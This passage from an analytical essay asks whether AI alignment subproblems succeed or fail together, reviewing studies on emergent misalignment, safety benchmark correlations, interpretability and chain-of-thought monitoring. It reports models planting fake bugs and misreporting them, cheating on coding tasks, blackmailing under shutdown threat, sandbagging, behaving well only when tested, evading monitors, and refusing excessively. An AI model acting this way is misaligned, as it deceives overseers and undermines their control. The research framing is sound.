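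Nadaf then tested the effects of removing and adding the shared subspace. After ordinary narrow fine-tuning, a judge model rated 27.7% of the answers as broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the network's activity throughout the fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model, without the narrow fine-tuning, produced misalignment that increased with the strength of the addition and reached 45.4%. A random addition of the same strength had no such effect. Changing this one subspace therefore changed the model's behaviour on many unrelated topics, as one would expect of a common cause.

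The drop to zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left nothing to spread to other topics. The result from adding the subspace doesn't have this problem. However, all the measurements come from one model, and in that model the security-course comparison did not work as it had for Betley and colleagues. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while the educational version produced 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf found the expected difference only in the direction of the first training step. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a shared structure carries misalignment across topics than that implied intent triggers it.

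Two further results fit the idea of a general character. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains produced more broad misalignment than the sum of the separate effects. We would expect this if examples from different domains were all evidence of the same kind of speaker. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the network's weights after training also failed, which suggests that a shared cause of this kind may be easier to prevent than to repair.

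Behaviours that get worse together can get worse by different amounts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that induce emergent misalignment. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They excluded test items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment.

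Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had deteriorated. Domingues and colleagues cite an earlier observation that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be chance. If the pattern is real, a model can acquire any of several bad characters, each of which damages a different set of behaviours. A failure of honesty would then suggest that other behaviours had also deteriorated, but it would not reliably show which ones.

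### Training for good character

A conjunctive model requires behaviours to succeed together, but emergent misalignment shows only that they can fail together. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, and had a language model write realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. They then trained a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. The training data was 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard data. They also trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation on the standard data alone.

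Both models then took 53 public and internal tests that other researchers or teams had built independently of the new training data. The model with the added conversations did better on 44, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In the more telling experiment, the added conversations were all about health. The model trained on them beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 non-health tests; 14 of the improvements were significant, as was one decline. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, although none of the added data concerned code. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. Its gain on a general misalignment test, from 84.0% to 87.7%, was small enough to be chance. When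 Jagadeesh and colleagues instead left out every health and science conversation, scores on health tests still improved by about as much as with the full dataset.

Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- **The reward.** Another model trained on the same conversations but earned its reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven. Exposure to the conversations was therefore not enough.
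- **Refusals.** The trained model refused more often, 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests against 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday chat the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Recognizing tests.** A model might behave better only when it can tell that someone is testing it. Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts from real users, and the trained model did better on 14 of these.

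The last two controls are less reassuring in detail. Seven of the 20 tests in the refusal analysis measure traits that the training rewarded. The average gain is 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13. The gain is close to zero on three of the tests closest to concealed misbehaviour: 0.002 for scheming, 0.011 for deception in tasks with images, and −0.003 for deception in written reasoning. Refusal can be the right answer in such tests, so leaving refusals out may hide some real improvement. Still, if a model avoids deception mainly by declining the task, the test does not show that it would be honest while doing it. In the control for test recognition, the average gain was 3.6 points on prompts from real users, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. The prompts from real users may have left less room for improvement, but the gap would also appear if some of the gain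 depended on recognizing a test.

The trained model's scores also fell less when the models were told to act as careless medical advisers. Its average on five health and mental-health tests dropped from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the comparison model's dropped from 0.395 to 0.144. The trained model was also more resistant to emergent misalignment when Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. However, they compared it there with a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general.

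OpenAI trained the models, built many of the tests and graded the results, and Jagadeesh and colleagues call for experiments on more diverse model families. Even so, the health-only result is the best evidence here for a common cause that makes aligned behaviours improve together, because it comes from an intervention with a matched comparison, and the training and the tests had little in common on the surface.

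### Scores across many models

If models differ in general character, the same models should do well on many behaviours. For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) wrote 904 scenarios in which good behaviour has a downside. In one, a user who claims experience with startups pushes the model to drop a correct criticism of a flawed business plan. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six groups: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored the responses of 24 models from nine developers from 1 to 5.

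The correlations between pairs of behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. Petrova and Burden also calculated the first principal component, the single weighted sum of the 37 scores that accounts for the most variation among the models. If every behaviour depended on a single trait, this component would account for all the variation. It accounted for 60.2%, and the second component for only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component rarely exceeds about 14%. Petrova and Burden compare the result to the general factor in human intelligence, a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

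Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, a measure of how closely a behaviour follows the component. Its loading was −0.113, while the other 36 were all positive, reaching 0.963. Petrova and Burden see this as a tension between self-preservation and general alignment, but the direction is hard to interpret because a 5 on their scale always means good behaviour, so a negative loading would mean that models with better scores elsewhere handled self-preservation slightly worse. Since the loading is close to zero, the safest conclusion is that self-preservation had little to do with the general factor.

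That exception matters out of proportion to its share of the 37 behaviours, because if a system resists shutdown, people can't rely on turning it off when solutions to the other subproblems fail.

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests and found a much weaker pattern. The average correlation was 0.107, which was above the range for randomly shuffled scores (−0.019 to 0.029) but far below 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% for shuffled scores.

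An average this low can hide strong correlations within small groups of tests. If every pair had a correlation of 0.107, the first component would account for only about 13% of the variation, before allowing for chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues found clusters, often among tests of the same thing, such as two tests of sycophancy. But two tests of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) were not strongly correlated. There was also some general signal, since when one test was left out, a component calculated from the others predicted models' rankings on it with an average correlation of 0.288.

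A forecast would change a great deal depending on whether the study that found a correlation of 0.54 or the one that found 0.107 is closer to the truth. Suppose five subproblems each have a 50% chance of being solved, and their shared success rate follows the beta distribution described earlier. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.54, the chance of solving all five would be 27%. With a correlation of 0.107 it would be 7%, and with independent outcomes 3%. These figures are only illustrative, because correlations between test scores can't simply stand in for correlations between solved subproblems.

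### Evidence against a single factor

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from educational testing to estimate the difficulty of questions from eight safety benchmarks and the ability of the language models that answered them. For the 134 models with complete scores, a single factor explained 47% of the variation in ability and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well.

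The first factor is called refusal strictness. Models that refused harmful requests on one benchmark tended to refuse them on another, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two closest benchmarks. The same models did worse on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with the second factor, truthfulness (0.01), but had a correlation of 0.65 with the third, contextual harm.

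The number and names of these factors are uncertain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues concede that they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. Only two benchmarks define the truthfulness factor, and one of them is a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The opposition between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is better supported, because it also appears in a separate study with different benchmarks.

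In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They expected benchmarks of the same concept to rank models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks generally did, but safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero with each other. However, models that scored well on refusal consistently tended to score badly on over-refusal. A concept such as bias may cover several things that need not go together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

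For agents, which take actions with software tools as well as answering questions, the evidence of a common factor is weaker still. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks, which test whether a model recognizes unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and whether it carries out harmful tasks. The median correlation between the benchmarks was 0.22, and a standard statistical check found no factor worth keeping, so Wang and colleagues make no claim about one. Their largest association, 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, was between the harmful-task benchmark and a separate test of disguised harmful requests, which should agree because both measure willingness to help with harm.

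Their data also show how a model can look safe because it is weak. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best of the 18 on avoiding harmful tasks, at 0.89 out of 1, perhaps partly because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. But it recognized only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the group.

### Trade-offs within a model

A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on every benchmark of harmful requests but becomes less useful. Scores on these benchmarks can therefore rise together for reasons that have little to do with good judgement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that an average over safety benchmarks can reward this, because it includes several similar refusal benchmarks and few that measure over-refusal.

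Carlsmith's definition of success includes being able to use a system's main benefits, so excessive refusal can prevent success even though it is not a catastrophe in itself. A developer who keeps losing customers to a less cautious rival may also relax the system's refusals. The rise in refusals in OpenAI's experiment is a mild form of this trade-off between caution and usefulness, though that model did no worse on tests of capability or following instructions.

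Petrova and Burden describe another trade-off, between persistence and corrigibility. Developers train agents to keep pursuing a goal because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is useless. But people must also be able to interrupt the agent, and an agent trained to overcome obstacles may treat an interruption as one more obstacle. If so, the training that makes an agent reliable at long tasks could also make it harder to correct. Petrova and Burden offer this as a possible explanation for the odd result on self-preservation, but they did not test it.

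General capability may also improve some behaviours and worsen others. In the agent study, models with more general knowledge did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the group from 21 models to 40, so it may not hold generally.

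### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What was scored | Average or median correlation | Conclusion about factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24, from nine developers | 37 behaviours, one judge model | 0.54 (average) | One factor, 60.2% of variation |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13, all from OpenAI | 33 alignment tests | 0.107 (average) | Some shared structure; first component 28.2% |
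| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | Varies in sign | Three factors, 77% of variation |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 | 3 agent-safety benchmarks | 0.22 (median) | No claim |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety | Often weak within a safety concept | No factor analysis |

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. An opposition between refusal and over-refusal can appear only if some tests penalize over-refusal separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included such a test. Petrova and Burden instead required helpfulness for the top score in every scenario, so a model that refused too readily might lose points on many behaviours at once, which would make the behaviours look more correlated.

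The grading method can also affect whether scores rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if both used a language model to grade free-form answers. This shared format predicted similarity better than a shared concept did. All 37 of Petrova and Burden's scores came from the same judge, so if it favoured some models' general style, those models would gain on every behaviour. Human raters' scores on 50 sample conversations had a correlation of 0.84 with the judge's, so a quirk of the judge is unlikely to explain the whole factor. But the humans and the judge rarely picked out the same faults, and a check on overall scores can't rule out a bias that affects all of them.

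These correlations are unstable when they are based on few models. Wang and colleagues initially had seven models and saw what looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. OpenAI, with 13 models, and Petrova and Burden, with 24, both had fewer models than behaviours or tests, which makes a factor analysis less dependable.

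The range of models tested also affects the correlations. Petrova and Burden's models came from nine developers and had average scores between 2.92 and 4.66. OpenAI's models came from one company and probably shared more of their training. If a general trait varies little within a group, most of the variation in scores will be specific to individual tests, and the correlations will be lower. So a low correlation among OpenAI's models is compatible with a strong general factor across the industry.

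Some of that industry-wide factor is probably capability. In 19 of Petrova and Burden's models, it correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability, which corresponds to about 52% of its variation. More capable models may be better at noticing manipulation or following complicated instructions, and they also tend to come from companies with more money for safety training. Among OpenAI's models, adjusting for capability cut the average correlation from 0.107 to 0.063 but left the first component's share almost unchanged, at 28.8%.

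Developers' common practices could produce much of the remaining correlation. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that behaviours may go together because developers apply similar training to all of them, and not because they share a source inside the model. A company that works hard on honesty probably works hard on resistance to manipulation too, even if it has to train each separately. Either explanation is a common cause for the purpose of forecasting joint success, but they differ in what a developer should do. If the source is a general character, training on a few traits may be enough, as OpenAI's health-only experiment suggests, but if it is the developer's effort, any behaviour the developer neglects will lag behind. The training experiments are stronger evidence because correlations across models can't distinguish these possibilities.

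### From behaviour scores to solved subproblems

Some of the subproblems depend partly on what people can do, as well as on how a system behaves. A general disposition to be honest would help with several of them. An honest system would point out flaws in work that people can't check, which helps with oversight. It would not conceal its aims, so there would be much less need to detect hidden ones. But it can't report an error it hasn't noticed, so oversight would still require some way for people to judge its work.

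Aligned behaviours can also rise together and all remain below the level that safety requires, because a correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are. Success across a long list of subproblems requires near-certainty on each. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model in Petrova and Burden's study, passed 90.0% of the scenarios and averaged 4.03 out of 5 for robustness, against 4.88 for safety. OpenAI's training reduced misbehaviour on a test of deceptive tool use from 91.3% of cases to 67.8%, which is a large improvement but leaves the model misbehaving in most cases.

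The studies also measure differences among existing models, but a forecaster needs to know how uncertain the character of a single, much more capable future model is, and whether that character will still govern all its behaviour. Emergent misalignment gives some reason to expect that it might, since the effect appears in models of many sizes and families. However, those models are all far from superintelligent, and a factor that links behaviours at one level of capability may not link them at another.

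A shared character would also weaken backups, such as using a second copy of a model to monitor the first. A monitor from a different model family might work better, even if it is less capable, provided that its training does not have the same flaws.

The most serious difficulty is that a model may act differently when tested. A model that recognized every test and always gave the answer its developers wanted would score well on honesty, corrigibility and everything else. Skill at passing tests would be the common cause that made its scores rise together. A strong general factor could therefore reflect either good character or consistent pretence.

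In a small experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then checked for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. When the models followed the instruction only on some items, the check caught 90% to 97% of cases. When they followed it on every item, the check caught only 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model that happens to be safer. Comparing the results with the same model's earlier scores caught 84% of the uniform cases, but this works only if the earlier scores were genuine. Models that had learned to evade such checks, instead of following an instruction, might be even harder to catch.

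OpenAI's tests on real users' prompts address part of this problem, because a model is less likely to recognize them as tests. Reading a model's written reasoning also helps. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a monitor reading this reasoning could detect misbehaviour at least as well after the training as before. Neither method would expose a model that behaves well in ordinary use and in its written reasoning but would misbehave if a rare opportunity arose.

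## Scientific understanding of neural networks as a shared cause

Engineers create a neural network by setting up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, not by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals the network has, if any, or what it will do in a situation unlike its training. Better knowledge of how networks represent goals, how training changes them and how they generalize would help with most of the five subproblems, which makes it a plausible common cause.

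### What the same knowledge would supply to each subproblem

Understanding neural networks better would probably help most with detecting hidden goals, because behavioural tests can't reveal them. If investigators knew how networks represent goals, they could look for hidden ones directly.

Understanding neural networks would help with generalization nearly as much. An engineer who could see that the cow detector relied on grass could predict that it would fail on a beach without testing it there. This ability matters more for advanced AI, because people can't safely create the situations that worry them most, such as a real opportunity for a system to escape control.

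For correctability, researchers would want to know how training an agent to persist at its tasks changes its response to interruption. They might then be able to train agents that persist without resisting interruption, or at least find out that they had failed. Correctability also requires someone who is willing to shut the agent down, and understanding neural networks does not provide that willingness.

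Looking inside a model would only partly help oversight. It could reveal a flaw that the model detected in its own work without reporting it, but not one that the model failed to detect.

A better scientific understanding of neural networks would help specification least. Engineers could find out sooner which goal their training examples had produced, and correct a bad proxy. But they would still have to decide what "drive safely and comfortably" should mean, and how much delay extra caution is worth.

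### Why ignorance is shared too

When developers understand neural networks poorly, they have to rely on assumptions they can't check. Their methods can still work, but methods that look quite different may rely on the same assumption. A common one is that a model trained to behave well will also behave well in situations its training didn't cover. Whether this is true of a given network doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it, so it is a common cause separate from understanding. Better understanding lets developers find out whether the assumption holds in time to change their methods.

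Suppose developers have three methods, any one of which would be enough, and there is a 50% chance that the assumption behind all three is true. Each method has an 80% chance of working if the assumption is true and a 10% chance if it is false, or 45% overall. If the methods were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one works. Because they share the assumption, the chance is only 63%.

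### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses of this kind. They were interested in defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety survives if some fail.

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model does the rating, following written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgements of a less capable supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform that supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the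 combined result, and repeats the process. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

For each technique they asked whether any of seven conditions could make it fail:

- **Safety tax.** The technique costs so much money or performance that developers won't use it.
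- **Capability.** AI becomes extremely capable, or its capability jumps suddenly.
- **Early deception.** Models begin pretending to share human goals early in their development.
- **Collusion.** AI systems cooperate against the people relying on them to check each other.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Someone produces, by accident or on purpose, the conditions in which narrow bad training spreads.
- **Evaluation.** Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
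- **Generalization.** Models extend their alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

Their answers were as follows, with "yes" meaning that the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
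| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Six of the seven techniques depend on how alignment training generalizes. A model that RLHF has taught to be honest may be honest only in situations like those in its training. Debate assumes that a model that learns honesty in debates will be honest elsewhere. Representation engineering, when developers combine it with training, might teach a model to deceive more skilfully. The exception is Scientist AI, which involves no alignment training, but it seems to depend on generalization too. It would still be a trained network that has to stay free of goals in new situations, and Dung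 and Mai acknowledge that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already build models. In Dung and Mai's table, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows, and RLHF differs only in being safe from collusion, since it involves no second AI. Dung and Mai explain the similarity by the shared procedure of training a model on a large amount of text and then training it further on feedback. All three methods also depend on tasks being easier to judge than to do. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent methods would provide.

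However, two techniques can get the same "yes" for different reasons. RLHF is vulnerable to high capability because people can't judge work far beyond their own skill, however gradually the models reach that point. RLAIF and weak-to-strong are vulnerable mainly to sudden jumps, which could leave the last generation of AI too weak to supervise the next. A slow rise to superhuman ability might therefore cause RLHF to fail but not RLAIF or weak-to-strong. Similarly, the student programmers who confused cosines with angles made the same mistake, but their programs rarely failed on the same input.

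The table records Dung and Mai's reasoned judgement, not measurements. They chose the techniques and conditions themselves and call the analysis exploratory. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail in other circumstances. The "generalization" column is so broad that it was bound to include most methods that train a network.

The published text differs from the table in three places, as does Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. According to the text, extreme capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, which the table leaves unclear. A passage in the discussion exempts representation engineering from the generalization problem, but the table and the detailed analysis describe it as vulnerable. If the text is right about iterated amplification, early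 deception threatens five techniques instead of four, and collusion threatens four instead of three. The count for generalization remains six.

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over more reliable ones. In the example of three methods, replacing one with an independent method that works only 30% of the time raises the chance that at least one works from 63% to 70%, although the replacement is less reliable on its own. They also suggest combining debate with representation engineering, since together the two cover every condition in their table except generalization, but nobody yet knows whether they are compatible.

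### One instrument for several subproblems

If understanding is a common cause, a single advance in it should help with several subproblems. The best recent example is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduces a method for listing the words a model is disposed to say, whether or not it ever says them.

A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and the last layer's list determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the list at an earlier layer would, on average, change the final list at that point in the text or later. They averaged over a thousand prompts, because in any single prompt a pattern might affect the output for reasons peculiar to that prompt. For each layer ℓ this gives a matrix J, which turns the layer's list h into scores for every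 word in the vocabulary:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

scores = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h(ℓ)))

Norm rescales the final list, W is the model's own table for converting that list into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool the Jacobian lens because this kind of matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian.

The model uses the patterns behind these words to reach its answers. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens partway through. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that these patterns make up less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. Without them, the model still writes fluently and recalls facts, but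 its multi-step reasoning falls to near zero.

The lens has given some help with each of the five subproblems:

**Oversight.** When Claude read code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out, "ERROR" appeared in the lens. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to plant a fake one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model switched to this plan, and "fake" appeared before its text contained any word suggesting deception. With the lens, a reviewer who couldn't assess the code would at least have known where to look for a problem.

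**Detection.** Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the scoring system used for training and to hide this. On ordinary prompts, including arithmetic, the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older and simpler tool, found neither word in the trained model.

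Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become misaligned more broadly. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared at the start of its answers to harmless coding requests. They were already there when the model had only trained on documents describing such cheating, before any reinforcement learning. They became stronger when it learned to cheat, and weakened but did not vanish after safety training. Researchers could thus follow a disposition through the stages of training even though the answers themselves looked normal.

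**Correctability.** Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that the executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on. After the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So part of its good behaviour under threat of shutdown depended on recognizing the test. In the other 167 runs it did not attempt blackmail, often reasoning that it was wrong.

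**Specification.** The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its principles, but not on how to behave in the task itself. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, its average dishonesty when reporting progress fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the newly implanted ethical words from the network raised the scores to 0.22 and 0.23, respectively. Developers may therefore be able to state some principles in words without first turning them into demonstrations or a reward formula, though they still have to choose the principles.

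Some of these results are stronger than others. The tests for hidden objectives had comparison models, and the swaps and removals show cause and effect. The audit cases came from transcripts that were already suspicious, so they give little idea of how often alarming words appear when nothing is wrong. The lens covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it can miss habits so well practised that they bypass this part of the network. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

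Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, assessed the work in a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives, and wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a particular investigation. He adds that almost no existing interpretability technique does better. Investigators can therefore use current understanding to find leads on several subproblems, but not to settle any of them.

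Using one instrument for everything can also weaken it as a check. If developers train a model until "honest" and "integrity" appear in the lens, the appearance of those words is no longer independent evidence of honesty. The same science can supply both a training method and a check on it, but the check is most informative when the training hasn't optimized for passing it.

### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

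The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, is easier to use than the lens. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, without knowing anything about the network's internals. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

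A model's written reasoning helps with several subproblems. A monitor can use it to see how the model reached an answer that people can't check, or to catch a plan the model hasn't yet carried out. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that reading it helped researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, so it can also guide training. Researchers also use it to find out whether a model knows it is being tested, as Anthropic did in the blackmail experiment. Unless they know this, they can't tell whether good test results will carry over to real use.

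In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their written reasoning even when told it was being monitored, and judged the risk to monitoring low for the time being. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, states that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Forkast, a news site, reports that controllability rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

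OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It has seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, which it takes to mean that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

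The two findings are hard to separate. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers written reasoning as well as actions. If the monitors in the simulation used that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be because the model reveals less, though results on other alignment tests make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. A loss of monitorability can therefore weaken oversight, detection and the measurement of alignment at once. It is a common cause of failure, and multiplying separate estimates for those subproblems would not account for it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a warning that reading written reasoning is a core part of safety against misalignment. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading this text, such as the Jacobian lens.

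### Objections

**What researchers learn may not carry over to the next architecture.** Forkast attributes part of Astra's opacity to "recurrent depth", a design in which a network runs the same layers repeatedly before producing a word and so does more of its work without writing it out. Monitoring that worked well on models that reasoned in writing would be less useful on such a network. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large commercial models and don't know how their findings change with a network's size.

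There is some evidence that findings transfer between models of similar design. Nanda's team reproduced the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, though he suspects that some of the finer details won't generalize. The method may also remain useful where the findings don't hold, because researchers can recalculate the matrix for each new network, and Nanda reports that as few as ten short prompts seem to be enough. It is unknown whether the words it yields would mean as much in a very different design. Either way, the objection lowers the chance that understanding will be good when it matters but doesn't remove the correlation, because a new architecture that made current knowledge obsolete would do so for detection, generalization and oversight together.

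**Understanding neural networks may speed up capabilities as much as safety.** Knowing which patterns underlie a model's multi-step reasoning could plausibly help someone build a model that reasons better. Dung and Mai note that RLHF similarly makes models more usable as well as less harmful. Faster capabilities progress would leave less time to solve every subproblem.

Even so, the trade may be worth making, because gains across several subproblems multiply together while the loss of time counts only once. Suppose there is a 60% chance of enough research time. With enough time, each of five subproblems has an independent 50% chance of being solved, and without it none are solved. Now suppose better understanding raises the 50% to 80% but cuts the chance of enough time to 40%. The chance of solving any particular subproblem hardly changes, from 30% to 32%, but the chance of solving all five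 rises from 1.9% to 13%. If specification stays at 50%, the chance of solving all five is 8.2%, still more than four times as high as before. The numbers are invented, and a large enough loss of time would reverse the result, but the example shows that judging interpretability research by its effect on one subproblem can greatly understate its value.

**Understanding may be unnecessary if behavioural training is enough.** Engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them. OpenAI's health-only experiment improved behaviour in unrelated areas, and nobody needed to know how the network stored what it learned. The company also describes alignment as its main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer. On this view, the important common cause is that good behaviour trained in one area spreads to others.

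The cases against this view involve training that looked sufficient but wasn't. After safety training, the model that had learned to cheat at coding behaved well in tests resembling ordinary chat but stayed misaligned as a coding agent. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard techniques together failed to remove a planted "backdoor", which made the model misbehave only when a certain phrase appeared. Researchers had induced the bad behaviour in both models, so neither case shows how often such failures arise on their own. The blackmail result is more worrying in this respect because nobody had planted anything in Sonnet 4.5, although removing patterns from a network puts it in a state it would never be in during normal use.

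Behavioural training might turn out to be enough. Developers would then solve several subproblems at once without understanding why, and success on these subproblems would be correlated because it depended on how networks happen to generalize. But developers couldn't tell from test scores alone whether the training had worked or the system was consistently pretending, so they would need some evidence from inside the network before relying on the system.

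## Research time as a shared cause

Gathering such evidence takes time, as does progress on every other subproblem. Researchers working on specification and detection may have no methods in common, but they share a deadline, which is the arrival of the first system capable enough for a failure to be catastrophic. If that system arrives early, researchers will have less time to work on all five subproblems.

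### One deadline for five subproblems

Suppose each of the five subproblems has a 1 − exp(−T/5) chance of being solved within T years. Each then has about an 18% chance of being solved in each year it remains open, and takes five years to solve on average. Suppose also that the subproblems are solved independently for a given T, and that T is equally likely to be 2 or 10 years.

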